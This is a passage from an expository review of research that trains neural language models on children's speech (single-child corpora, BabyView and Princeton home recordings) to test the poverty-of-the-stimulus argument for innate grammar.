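Defenders of general-purpose learning can reply that these experiments used the wrong learner. Yang and colleagues tried building three biases that might resemble a child's into theirs, using the 10-million-word corpus without direct evidence. They first trained some transformers on a made-up language of matching brackets, which has nesting but no words. They taught others to direct their attention along the phrase structure that a parsing program had assigned to each sentence. In a third group, they simulated a young child's short memory by penalising attention to distant words, and reduced the penalty by 40 per cent with each pass. The penalty lowered the attention score of a word ten places back by 6 points in the first pass and by 0.06 in the tenth.

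On general grammar tests, the transformers guided by phrase structure did best, followed by those with the short memory. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller. Phrase structure helped with reflexives and questions, and the bracket language combined with the short memory helped with islands, but no single change helped with everything. Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each bias, so other versions might do better.

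Another problem with this reply is that children have no parsing program. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children might work out basic phrase structure from intonation or meaning before they learn to form questions. A learner with a tree-shaped architecture would still need either innate knowledge or evidence that plain text lacks.

Longer training might also lead models to the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers adopted it long after they had mastered the training examples. Yang and colleagues stopped training once predictions on held-out text no longer improved, so they could have missed a similar late change. But a rule that emerges only after dozens of passes through the training data would be hard to compare with a child's learning.

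The other reply is that children get clues to phrase structure from things transcripts leave out, such as intonation, the visible scene and the speaker's meaning. Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim found in 2024 that networks generalised more hierarchically when trained on the meanings of sentences as well as their words, though their result, like most of the positive ones, came from artificial data. Vision is a less promising explanation, since blind children also learn language.

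Even among text-only experiments, results vary with how the networks are trained on the speech. Mueller and Linzen's best network mostly moved the correct auxiliary, while Yedetore and colleagues' networks, trained on more child-directed speech, mostly moved the wrong one. The experiments differ in architecture, pretraining, and the number and kind of pairs. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time to find out which matters.

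## Models trained on the recordings of a single child

Almost every model trained on speech to children, including the networks that failed to learn the rule for yes/no questions, had used transcripts from many families. A child learns only from the speech around them, and Qin, Wang and Lake (2024), in *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, give this as their reason for training networks on one child's input at a time.

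Pooling transcripts from many families gives a model more text, and more varied text, than one family's recordings can. In one home, "cow" might come up mainly in a favourite picture book. In transcripts from hundreds of families it also comes up at the zoo, in songs and over breakfast, so a model has a better chance of learning how people generally use the word. A model trained on one child's recordings has to separate the regularities of English from one family's habits, as the child does.

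When a model is trained on one child's recordings, failure to learn a pattern is weaker evidence than success, because no recording covers everything a child hears. If the model learns the pattern, the child's input contained enough evidence for a learner of its kind, but if it fails, the child may have heard the evidence when nobody was recording.

### One boy's recordings

For the SAYCam project, three English-speaking children wore head-mounted cameras for a few hours a week, from the age of six to eight months until 24 to 31 months, producing 100 to 200 hours of video per child. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, used the recordings of a boy known as S, the only one of the three with a large part of his speech transcribed. They kept only what adults said to him between 6 and 25 months. That left about 225,000 tokens for training,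 which they estimated at 0.5 to 4 per cent of what he heard in his first two years. The average child in the Denver recordings hears that many words in 18 days.

The researchers trained an LSTM and a simpler network that guesses a word from its neighbours on either side. Both represent each word as a list of 512 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The models separated nouns from verbs, and verbs that take an object from those that don't. Among the nouns, animals, clothes and body parts formed separate groups. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" were also close together, which Wang and colleagues traced to one farm-themed picture book that a parent had read to S.

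They also removed a noun or verb from each of 2,412 short contexts, such as "we are going to ___ here", and tested whether the networks predicted the right one of the two categories. The LSTM was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing a verb. For "we might go to the ___ today", it gave "library" a probability of 61 per cent and "beach", the word the parent had used, 9 per cent. The network had learned that a noun belongs there and, apparently, where this family tended to go. The test sentences came from a random sample of the transcript, so some may belong to the same conversations as the training sentences.

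The results on grammar were weaker. Wang and colleagues used the parts of the Zorro grammar test whose words all occurred in the boy's transcripts. The LSTM scored 68 per cent on pairs such as "this toy" and "this toys", but only 56 per cent on subject-verb agreement. It did well on some sets testing quantifiers and pronoun forms, but so did models that counted only single words or pairs of words.

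Qin and colleagues repeated the work to see whether the results depended on the particular child or type of network. They added two children from CHILDES: Sarah, an American girl recorded from the age of two to five, and Ellie, a British girl recorded from nine months to five years. For comparison, they used a similar amount of Wikipedia text and a much larger collection of North American speech to children. They trained six networks, with between 3 and 27 million weights, on each corpus and rebuilt Zorro from words that occur in all five corpora. The table shows the average score of the six networks.

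| Training text | Tokens | Vocabulary | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (SAYCam) | 212,000 | 2,350 | 67.4 |
| Sarah | 221,000 | 2,333 | 68.8 |
| Ellie | 240,000 | 2,780 | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | 261,000 | 8,833 | 59.8 |
| Many children (CHILDES) | 8,164,000 | 15,762 | 83.4 |

Models trained on each of the three children's recordings scored close to one another and well above those trained on Wikipedia. Part of the gap comes from the kinds of sentence in the test. The Wikipedia sample contained no sentence beginning with "give", so the models trained on it did badly on pairs such as "give her the purple bear" and "the purple bear gave her". The type of network made little difference with so little text, but with the pooled corpus the best transformer scored almost ten points higher than the smallest LSTM.

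All the single-child models did well on sentences with "there is" and on pronoun forms, preferring "she gave the baby my book" to "the baby gave she my book". They stayed near chance on subject-verb agreement when a relative clause separated the two. English-speaking children start to use agreement endings reliably between 26 and 46 months, so Wang and colleagues suggested that their boy's recordings, which stop at 25 months, might end too early. But Sarah's and Ellie's recordings run to the age of five, and the models trained on them also stayed near chance. The amount of text is a more likely explanation than the child's age. Models trained on the pooled corpus did better on average, though their scores varied considerably from run to run.

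### Adding what the child saw

The SAYCam cameras also recorded what S was looking at, so researchers can give a model some of the setting that a transcript leaves out. Wang and colleagues gave their LSTM video frames from the moment of each utterance, encoded by a separate network trained without labels on the same boy's video. The LSTM's perplexity fell from 24.8 to 22.1, and its predictions of nouns and verbs improved most. Sometimes a frame helped even when it didn't show the object, as when a view of the kitchen made "banana" more likely. However, the frames hardly changed how the LSTM represented words, and word similarities from the LSTMs with and without frames correlated at 0.82.

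A model can learn to predict words without learning what they refer to. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of the boy's video and the accompanying speech. If S was awake for 11 hours a day, that is about 1 per cent of his waking life between 6 and 25 months. The network learned to represent pictures and words in a shared space, where words were close to the scenes they had occurred with. It learned what many of the words in the recordings refer to, and could match some of them to pictures of objects it had not seen before.

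The network therefore learned some word meanings by association alone, without built-in assumptions about what words refer to. It had trouble with "hand", which babies usually learn early. Vong told Elizabeth Gibney of *Nature* that babies have hands and a lot of experience with them, which the model lacked. A head-mounted camera records where a child's face is pointing, but not what the child is reaching for. The study tested words and their referents, so it provides no evidence about how sentences are built.

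### Sixteen children, one recipe

Qin and colleagues' pooled corpus was about 35 times larger than any one child's and more varied, so either difference could explain the higher score of the model trained on it. Feng and Frank kept the number of words fixed and varied the homes they came from. They used automatic transcripts of BabyView, a collection of videos that young children recorded with wearable cameras. After filtering, the transcripts contain 4.67 million words of English, about what the average Denver child hears in a year.

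The researchers took 100,000 words from the recordings of each of 16 children, about eight days of listening at the Denver rate. They drew three samples per child and trained a small GPT-2 on each sample with three random seeds, which gave 144 models. They then tested every model on predicting held-out speech from all 16 homes.

For all 16 children, the model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from the other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word (95 per cent interval 0.62 to 0.92), so the model typically gave a word from its own child's home about 1.7 times as much probability. The advantage was just as large when the researchers tested only what other people in the home said, so the models had not simply learned how one toddler talks.

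About 95 per cent of the advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, which made up only 6 per cent of the words tested. A model that has not seen the name of a family's dog has to assemble it from pieces of words, each of them unlikely, whereas a model trained on that family's recordings has probably seen the name. The advantage averages roughly 12 bits for each missing word and about 0.04 bits for each of the others. Names, household expressions, words for rare objects and transcription errors could all contribute, but Feng and Frank did not separate their effects.

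A model based on five-word counts showed the same pattern. Its results correlated at 0.91 with those of the neural networks across the 240 pairings of a model with the home of a child it was not trained on, after adjusting for homes that were easy or hard for every model to predict. The count model and the networks therefore largely agreed on which homes were alike, and much of what the networks learned about a home was which words occur there and which tend to follow one another. Feng and Frank do not conclude that each home has its own grammar. The models' scores on Zorro varied little between children compared with the variation between samples and seeds. In a related set of runs of the same size, the average score was about 58 per cent, so the models had learned too little grammar for differences between homes to show up clearly.

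Some of what a model learned about a home remained useful for a long time. Feng and Frank trained models on recordings from a home up to a certain date and tested them on what other people in that home said later. The table shows how much better these models did than models trained on recordings from other homes.

| Time since the last training recording | Advantage (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 0.64 |
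| 3–6 months | 0.53 |
| 6–12 months | 0.46 |
| Over 12 months | 0.33 |

The decline could come from new topics and routines or from changes in how people talk to an older child. The recordings cannot separate these explanations, because the children get older as time passes.

The researchers also built eight artificial homes from the synthetic conversations of TinyDialogues. When all eight had the same mix of conversations, models had no advantage at home. As the mixes diverged, the advantage grew steadily to 2.1 bits. When word frequencies differed about as much as in BabyView, the advantage was also similar to BabyView's. But changing only the people the child talked to produced an advantage of 0.98 bits, about four times what the difference in word frequencies would predict.

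### More children, same number of words

To test the effect of variety, Feng and Frank built training texts of 100,000 words from 1, 3, 10 or all 18 of the children in BabyView. The loss on held-out speech from all the children fell by about 0.124 bits per word for each unit increase in ln *k*, where *k* is the number of children. Going from one child to 18 therefore lowered the loss by about 0.36 bits per word (0.124 × ln 18).

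Much of this gain probably arises because the test speech came from the same 18 children, so a training text that included all of them was bound to resemble it more closely. The match in word frequencies between the training text and the test speech explained 93 per cent of the variation in loss, while the number of children explained 67 per cent. The researchers did not test the models on a child from outside the group, which would show whether variety helps a model handle speech from a new home.

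Scores on Zorro rose by only 0.2 points for each unit of ln *k*, an increase that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). Repeating the experiment with 250,000 words gave a larger gain of 0.6 points, but its significance depended on the scoring method. More variety in a corpus of the same size therefore did little for grammar. This suggests that the model trained on the pooled corpus in the study by Qin and colleagues scored so much higher mainly because that corpus was larger. But a model has to learn some grammar before varied examples can improve it, so variety may matter more with millions of words.

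The BabyView families also filled in the CDI, a checklist of the words a child knows, so Feng and Frank could test whether a model trained on recordings from a child's home predicted which words that child said. The model did slightly better than chance, but a count of how often each word occurred did better. After they controlled for word frequency, the model's advantage over chance disappeared.

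For ten children, the researchers also deleted either the child's own speech or the same number of words at random from the training text. Deleting the child's speech raised the loss on all the homes by 0.26 bits per word and left the Zorro score almost unchanged. Models trained only on adult speech, like those of Wang and colleagues, may therefore predict conversation less well without learning less grammar.

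### A thousand days at home

All these models learned from a small sample of a child's days. For the First 1,000 Days project, a Princeton University team led by Uri Hasson recorded far more, using cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) modelled eight of the children in *The Richness of Experience*, a preprint from March 2026. *Science* published the study in November, as Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N+1*. Her account agrees with the preprint on the main findings, and the preprint gives the detailed figures.

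The recordings of the eight children cover a median of 960 days. Software found when the child was present, picked out the speech nearby and transcribed it, producing between 6 and 27 million words per child. The average Denver child hears about 12 million words in 960 days.

Because a baby has to find the words in continuous sound, Raviv and colleagues built a model that learns from audio instead of text. It has two parts, both of which start with random weights:

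- The encoder cuts the sound into steps of 20 milliseconds and learns to assign each step to one of 512 units. It does this by predicting the units of stretches that the training procedure has hidden from it, without any labels for speech sounds.
- The decoder reads the sequence of units and learns to predict the next one, much as a text model predicts the next word. Sequences that it can predict reliably go into a growing dictionary.

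The model trained on its child's recordings in chronological order, one simulated day at a time. Training started at the age of two months with about two hours of speech a day, and this rose to eight hours by 14 months to imitate a baby's lengthening waking day. At the end of each simulated day, the model trained again on a selection of earlier speech that favoured recent days. Raviv and colleagues compare this replay to the way the brain is thought to strengthen memories during sleep. They tested the model every week on speech from the following week, which it had not yet trained on.

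The model for a child the researchers call Coral learned 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English by about 15 simulated months. The exception, the middle sound of "measure", was too rare. The other seven models learned between 36 and 38. A sound counted as learned once at least 30 per cent of its occurrences fell into units that stood for that sound at least half of the time. That is a fairly lenient standard, but the researchers trained the model without labelling the sounds.

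A word counted as learned once the model had predicted its sounds with steady confidence on at least 15 occasions. By 24 months, Coral's model had learned nearly all of the 649 CDI words that the researchers used, and thousands of words overall. At 12 months, Coral's parents reported that she understood 97 of the CDI words. Across the eight child-model pairs, the child and the model reached the same vocabulary sizes an average of 22 days apart, and at most 56 days apart.

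### How much speech and how much repetition

The researchers trained Coral's model again on part of each day's speech. With 10 per cent, a little under an hour a day, it learned none of the CDI words by 24 months. With 30 per cent, about 2.6 hours a day, it learned 80 of the 649. With 70 per cent, it learned about 90 per cent as many as with all the speech. Learning rarer words took even more speech. With half of the speech, the model learned only 19 per cent of the total vocabulary it could learn from all of it.

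The audio model thus used its data much less efficiently than the text models trained on SAYCam. A tenth of Coral's speech is still about a million words a year, several times as many as the boy's whole transcript. That transcript was enough for a network to learn to sort nouns from verbs. The audio model had to work out the sounds and words, which text already supplies, before it could learn anything else.

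The model also seems to need more speech than children do. Coral's full recordings supplied about 10 million words a year. An average Denver child hears slightly less than half of that and still eventually learns thousands of words. The comparison is rough, because the two projects counted words differently and the Princeton team based its daily amounts on 20-minute stretches of continuous talk. Unless the researchers adjusted the settings for each share of the speech, a model trained on a tenth of the data also received about a tenth as many weight updates, so the experiment may show the effect of less training as well as less speech.

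Coral's model learned few words with only one to five exposures a day, counting the day's own speech as the first. It needed 25 to 30, and more made little difference. At 25 exposures, a day with eight hours of speech is followed by 192 hours of replay, which a child would have to go through at 16 times normal speed to fit into 12 hours of sleep. Over a year, the model processes about 250 million words, which an average Denver child would need 54 years to hear. The replay is more realistic than ordinary repeated passes, since the model never trains on speech from later days, but it involves more repetition than the ten passes that the BabyLM rules allow.

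### How much of the match is built in

Raviv and colleagues conclude that the models' vocabularies grew much as the children's did, and that the models reproduced the differences between children. Some children learned half of the CDI words by 12 months and others only by 22, and each child's model reached that point at nearly the same age. But the researchers used each child's own CDI results to help set three properties of that child's model.

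| Setting | What it controls | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per hour of speech | How often the weights change | The model makes about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words |
| Daily exposures | How much replay follows each day | Whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 brought the model's curve closest to the child's |
| Decoder's learning rate | How quickly the model learns sequences of sounds | It rises around the age at which the child knew half of the CDI words |

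The number of updates per hour, *U*, follows from

*U* ≈ 100,000 / (*H* × *X*)

where *H* is the number of hours of speech the model has heard by the age at which its child understood 50 words, and *X* is the number of daily exposures. Suppose, for illustration, that one child understood 50 words after 1,000 hours of speech and another after 1,600, and that both models have 25 exposures. The first model then makes 4 updates per hour and the second 2.5. The updates per hour also fix the batch size, the amount of speech the model processes before each change to its weights.

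A child who was slow to understand words therefore gets a model that learns slowly, with a decoder that becomes effective later. The model would probably learn slowly even if it were trained on a quicker child's recordings, so most of the agreement between models and children on when they reach half of the CDI words comes from the fitting and is not a prediction. Agreement is weaker where the researchers fitted the model less directly. The models only partly captured the differences in how steeply vocabulary grew, and they tended to start late and then catch up quickly.

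The fitting also bears on Frank's finding that children's word learning speeds up with age while that of ordinary language models does not. The Princeton models do speed up, but the researchers built this into the training by starting the decoder's learning rate low, raising it on an S-shaped schedule, and quadrupling the daily amount of speech in the first year or so. The models' acceleration therefore cannot explain why children accelerate.

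The children's data also have problems. The CDI's questions about which words a child understands stop at 16 months in this study, so the researchers used a formula to extend each child's curve to later ages. Three of the eight models had only enough speech for 14 to 20 months of training, and the researchers extended their curves in the same way. For those children, the later part of the comparison is between two extrapolations. The parents of one child, whom the researchers call Beryl, reported that she understood more than 150 words at eight months, but her model did not reach that number until 11 months. The gap may be due more to errors in the parents' report than to the model.

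The two curves also measure different things. Parents tick a word on the CDI if the child understands it. The Princeton model only has to predict the word's sounds in context, and since it receives only sound, it cannot learn what "ball" refers to. The model trained on S's video had some access to meaning.

Finally, the models were trained on synthetic speech, because the original recordings were full of echoes, background noise and people talking over one another. The researchers had a speech program read the transcripts aloud in eight adult female voices, one of which was modelled on the child's mother and read 30 per cent of the text. The program could already pronounce English words, and it produced each sentence cleanly and without interruption. This removed the natural melody of the original speech and the voices of the father and siblings. Babies also have to learn to separate speech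 from noise, and Raviv and colleagues left the first two months of simulated life empty for a later version of the model that would learn to do this.

Some of the results don't depend on the fitting. One design, starting from random weights, found most of the sounds of English and thousands of recurring words in the speech of eight homes, without any labels, text or word boundaries. None of the settings specified which words to learn. The models learned nouns in an order that agreed well with the children's, though less well where there was little training data. That agreement still needs checking against a count of how often each noun occurred in the home. The researchers could also train all eight models with the same settings, or fit the settings to a child's first year and predict the second. If the models still predicted how the children's vocabularies diverged, the differences in what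 the children heard would explain part of the differences in how fast they learned.

Raviv and colleagues left syntax to future work. They tested only sounds and single words, so their results do not show whether a child's own recordings contain enough evidence to learn the rule for yes/no questions. Researchers could use the transcripts to find out. The transcripts contain up to 27 million words from one home, which is more than Yedetore and colleagues had from all the American families in their corpus and about a hundred times as many as the single-child text models were trained on.

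## What a match or mismatch with children allows one to conclude

If a network trained on the recordings from one home learned the hierarchical rule for yes/no questions, that would be good evidence that a child's input contains enough information to learn the rule, but it would not show that the child learned it in the same way. If the network failed, the cause could be the text, the network or the training recipe, and the failure alone would not show which.

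Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, work out when a result from a model carries over to children. They divide a learner's situation into its inductive bias and its environment, which includes how much language it gets, what kind, and whether pictures or other people come with it. An advantage is anything in either part that makes the learner more likely to acquire a given piece of knowledge. To find out whether children need a particular advantage, researchers take it away from a model, which they could not do to a child, and test whether the model still learns. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that simulating a whole childhood of language with a model takes about a week on one computer.

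### What a success shows

The argument from a model's success to a claim about children has four premises:

- The model learned the rule itself, and not a shortcut that happens to pass the test.
- Its training gave it no more evidence for the rule than a child gets.
- It had no other advantage over a child, such as a built-in preference for phrase structure.
- The things a child has and the model lacks, such as sight and conversation, do not make the rule harder to learn.

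If all four conditions hold, a child could learn the rule from ordinary input without a language-specific bias, but each condition is open to doubt. Models that only count five-word sequences beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets, so shortcuts are common. A model that makes ten passes through its corpus is trained on every example ten times. Sight and sound give a baby clues but also create problems, because the baby has to separate speech from other noise before learning anything from it, while a text model starts with clean words.

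The premise about other advantages is the hardest to check. Warstadt and Bowman list the advantages of each learner. Children have their senses, intonation, people who respond to them, and perhaps a language-specific bias. Models have far more text, much of it edited, as well as punctuation, precise arithmetic and a larger working memory. A child-sized corpus removes the advantage in quantity but leaves the larger working memory and, in most corpora, the punctuation.

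Warstadt and Bowman define a learner's innate advantage as the probability that it ends up with an acceptable generalisation in a typical environment:

A(*L*, *H*\*) = Σ P(*e*), summed over all environments *e* for which *L*(*e*) is in *H*\*

Here *L*(*e*) is the generalisation that learner *L* reaches in environment *e*, *H*\* is the set of generalisations that count as human-like, and P(*e*) is the probability of the environment. If a learner is equally likely to receive any of ten corpora and would learn the rule from seven of them, its advantage is 0.7. Researchers can estimate this for a network by training it many times, though this takes a lot of compute. They cannot estimate it for a child, because they cannot repeat the child's learning in another environment.

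Warstadt and Bowman therefore resort to a thought experiment comparing a newborn with an untrained network. The newborn is surely more likely to favour grammars like those of human languages. Untrained networks show no strong preference for hierarchical rules, and networks trained on child-like amounts of data are poor at combining the meanings of known words in new ways. Networks in general are therefore unlikely to have an unfair head start over children, though a particular network might have one for a particular rule.

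The model does not have to be free of biases. Every learner prefers some generalisations to others, and people who reject innate grammar do not deny that children have general-purpose biases. A more flexible model does not always have the advantage, since a program that considers only a few types of grammar, one of which suits English, has a bigger head start than a transformer that can represent almost anything. It is also unclear which biases are specific to language. Music and the categories people sort things into also have hierarchical structure, so a general preference for hierarchy might not count as knowledge of grammar.

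Even a sound argument from a model's success does not show that children have no inborn bias. Warstadt and Bowman point out that something learnable may still be innate, since a child born with the knowledge would be ahead of one who had to acquire it. A nativist who accepted that a rule was learnable could no longer cite the poverty of the stimulus as a reason for thinking it innate, but could still cite how quickly and uniformly children acquire it.

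### What a failure shows

To conclude from a model's failure that children have an inborn bias, researchers would have to show that the model had everything a child has except that bias. No existing model comes close. Warstadt and Bowman conclude that successes are more informative in practice, because it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it a child's physical and social experience.

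One of their examples concerns irregular plurals. Suppose researchers want to know whether a learner needs at least 50 examples of such a noun to tell that it is plural, so they delete examples until fewer than 50 remain. Suppose also that the corpus contains an unnaturally large number of agreement errors with these nouns. If the model learns the plurals anyway, the result is stronger because the model succeeded despite the errors. If it fails, the errors may be the cause, and a child who heard fewer of them might have succeeded.

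Deleting evidence is also uninformative if the model had not learned the rule with that evidence. When Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that directly support the right rule for yes/no questions, their transformers' scores hardly changed, but the scores were already close to chance. We can therefore conclude little about whether a learner who can master the rule needs those sentences.

The table sets out what success and failure support with each amount of data.

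| Training text | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Child-sized | The input is enough for a learner with this model's biases. Children might still learn differently. | This model with this recipe did not learn the rule. Other models, or children's other sources of information, might make the difference. |
| Vast | The network can represent the rule, and the text contains evidence for it. A child's input might not. | More text of this kind is not enough for this learner. Something else has to change. |

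Yang and colleagues' transformers illustrate both child-sized cases. After training on 50 million words, they had learned to reject most questions out of "after" clauses but not to form yes/no questions. LLaMA's success with linked gaps and GPT-2's failure on the same sentences both belong in the vast row, because LLaMA was trained on hundreds of thousands of years' worth of text and GPT-2 on about 730 years' worth.

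A vast corpus can contain less of a particular construction than a smaller one. GPT-2 scored 44 per cent on "wanna" questions, while Yang and colleagues' transformers scored 75 per cent after training on 50 million words. Web text may contain too little of the casual speech in which people say "wanna". A model's failure after training on a vast corpus therefore shows that a learner needs something other than more text only if the corpus included the construction.

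Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* that networks can help make the case for nativism. The poverty of the stimulus argument has always been weakened by the difficulty of assessing what a child's evidence warrants, and a network's behaviour offers an estimate. But the estimate is for a learner like that network, and a better general-purpose learner might learn more from the same text.

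Nativists also dispute the successes. Some networks have learned to associate words with objects from footage recorded by one child's head-mounted camera, and others have learned syntax from a few years' worth of language. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Bowers argues that these networks' training environments and learning resources are a poor match for a child's, and that the overall record points to innate linguistic knowledge. The mismatch weakens the successes as evidence, but it also weakens the failures that nativists cite in support of their own view.

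### Models that predict better than people

A model can also differ from people by predicting text too well. Until about 2022, models that predicted text more accurately also had surprisals that matched people's reading times more closely. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, show that the most accurate models now fit reading times worse than weaker ones do.

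One explanation for the mismatch between language models and human readers involves two kinds of memory. Large models retain far more of their training text, so after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" they predict "Tupelo", a word that many readers could not. Transformers also have an almost perfect record of the text in front of them, so when a passage repeats, they predict the repeated words with near certainty, unlike people. People accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty" more often than transformers do, probably because "table" interferes with their memory of "keys".

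Oh and Linzen recommend training on less text, as in the BabyLM competition. This would give a model fewer facts to memorise and might keep it from learning to copy repeated passages, an ability that transformers develop only after a lot of training, though they say nobody yet knows whether BabyLM text solves either problem. Even a small transformer can look back at every word in its passage, so limiting its training data does not give it a child's working memory. This matters when a model's success is used to draw conclusions about children, because a rule linking words far apart in a sentence may be easier for a learner that always has access to both words.

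### Imitating a child's learning

Warstadt and Bowman need a model only to show that something is possible. Emmanuel Dupoux has a more ambitious aim. In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (2016), he proposes to "reverse-engineer" the infant by building a system that learns language as infants do when given the same input. He requires that the system work at full scale and not only on toy languages, that its input be as close as possible to what reaches a child's senses, and that researchers give the system and people the same tests.

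He insists on realistic input because small simplifications can change the learning problem. Several studies had shown that a program could discover a language's vowels and consonants by grouping similar sounds, but they used tidy measurements or artificial data. On continuous speech, one such program found fragments of about 30 milliseconds, much shorter than a vowel or consonant. Simplification can also make the problem harder than it is for a child, as when a transcript leaves out the intonation that marks where phrases begin and end. By this standard, all the text models are solving a different problem from the one a baby faces. The Princeton audio models come closer, though they learned from synthetic speech.

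Dupoux calls a person and a machine "cognitively indistinguishable" on a set of tests if their results overlap numerically. That is a demanding standard if the tests cover every age and every level of language, from sounds to meaning. Dupoux accepts that two learners could still meet it while working in completely different ways, since it concerns what they know and not how they process it. A match in the order and timing of learning would be stronger evidence of a shared method than a match in final scores, but so far the order in which text models learn words has matched children's order no better than word frequency does.

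Comparing models fairly with each other matters as much as comparing them with children. Linzen's *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) criticised the model rankings of the time for ignoring how much text each model had learned from. T5 beat BERT, a model of similar design, by more than 20 points on a popular set of language tasks, but T5 had trained on about 130 billion words and BERT on 3.3 billion. Linzen argued that such rankings mix the effects of architecture, corpus size and computing power, and penalise models that learn well from tens of millions of words.

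Linzen asked for standard corpora, some of them under 100 million words, and a ranking of models trained on speech to children. He also asked for separate tests in several languages, and for scores on each grammatical pattern as well as an average. The BabyLM competition has since supplied the standard corpora, but its headline scores are still averages, which can hide the fact that a model does badly on most patterns and very well on one.

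### Whether models refute innate grammar

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they learn grammar with a relatively unconstrained architecture. Linguists replied within months, for example in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). For the refutation to work, the same model must have weak biases and learn grammar from about as much data as a child gets. Large models train on far more than that, so the argument depends on small ones.

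Bazin and colleagues argue that the small models' results do not refute the poverty of the stimulus argument. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human scores on any test of syntax, do worse on the constructions that the argument is about, and mostly prefer surface rules to hierarchical ones. They criticise the psycholinguists and philosophers who cite BabyLM as a refutation, not its organisers, who do not claim one. Bazin and colleagues also say that the results do not prove innate grammar necessary.

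The reply is right about grammar as a whole, but the poverty of the stimulus argument consists of a separate argument for each construction. A small model that learned one disputed rule would count against the claim that this rule has to be innate, whatever its score on the others. The best candidates so far are the transformers that learned to reject questions out of "after" clauses and to match a reflexive with the nearer of two people. The finding about "after" clauses is in doubt, because models of similar size showed no such knowledge in the stricter test by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues.

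Bazin and colleagues also count Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald among those who say that models refute the argument. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a response to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use a dialogue between a formal linguist and a computational scientist to defend the broader position that models can inform linguistics. They reject the idea that learning from strings of words, as simple word-count models did, prevents a model from being linguistically competent. They also reject the idea that research as it stands in 2026 marks the limit of what models can reveal. Both points weaken arguments from failure, since a later model might succeed on the same corpus, but neither makes the present failures a refutation of Chomsky.

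### When the learner matters more than the text

With so few words, a result may depend more on the network than on the language it was trained on. Ryan Cotterell raises this objection in a paper about reading. According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal under some language model. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this predicts nothing until someone fixes the model, because almost any pattern of difficulty *d* has a model that fits it exactly:

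*q*(*u*) = e^(−*d*(*u*)) / *Z*

Here *u* is a possible next word and *Z* is the sum of e^(−*d*) over all possible next words, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are three possible words with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their surprisals, in natural logarithms, are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each surprisal is the word's difficulty minus 0.59, so the theory fits perfectly. It would fit just as well if the difficulties were 3, 2 and 1.

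To avoid this, a theorist has to choose the model for reasons unrelated to reading times. Cotterell sees two problems with trying to do so by training on what children hear. First, what children hear is not obviously a guide to how adults process sentences. Second, the amount is too small to determine the model. Unlimited text and perfect training would produce the best approximation to the source that the model's design allows, but a child's amount of text doesn't guarantee this, and the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the starting weights largely determine the result. Unless researchers can justify those choices as facts about people, the model is still arbitrary.

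Several experiments on grammar support him. McCoy and colleagues trained copies of one network that differed only in their random seed, and the copies varied widely in how often they followed the hierarchical rule. Huebner and colleagues improved scores on Zorro far more by changing a model's size and training method than by changing its text. The text clearly mattered in other work, where all of Mueller and Linzen's networks did better on questions after training on speech to children than after training on Wikipedia. In the BabyView study, the text had a large effect on which words a model predicted and little effect on its grammar.

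Nativists similarly argue that if a child's input is too small to determine a grammar, something in the child determines it. Cotterell's objection weakens arguments from a network's failure more than arguments from its success. A network that learns the right rule mainly because of its architecture has still learned it without built-in knowledge of language, provided the architecture contains none. But a network that fails may have failed only because of its architecture, in which case we can't conclude anything about the corpus from its failure.

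### Explanations for the data gap

In 2023 Frank proposed three explanations for the data gap between children and language models, which could all be true at once: what evolution has built into the brain, information from the other senses, and the social interaction in which children hear much of their language. Children may also learn more efficiently. Frank added that part of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

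One argument for built-in knowledge or structure is that the amount of speech children hear has little effect on when they reach some milestones. Dupoux notes that this amount can vary more than tenfold between children, yet they start to babble in syllables between 6 and 10 months. If the age of babbling varied as much as the input, some children would start at six months and others at five years. This suggests that a modest amount of speech is enough to trigger a largely pre-prepared development, but the same may not apply to grammar. For grammar, the best evidence is that the only network McCoy and colleagues found to be consistently hierarchical was one they had supplied with correct syntax trees. The three biases that Yang and colleagues built in helped only in some cases. So a structural bias can help a network, but these experiments cannot show that children have one.

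Less evidence supports a role for perception than one might expect. Adding images has not improved the grammar of BabyLM entries, and Warstadt and Bowman describe an earlier study in which models trained on pictures and text learned language no better than those trained on the text alone. Both results may reflect poor data, since captions contain no conversation and still pictures show no movement. Linzen doubts that any plausible amount of seeing and touching could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, but he wants researchers to test this. Blind children learn to talk, so sight cannot be essential, but Yedetore and Kim's results with neural networks suggest that other sources of meaning may matter.

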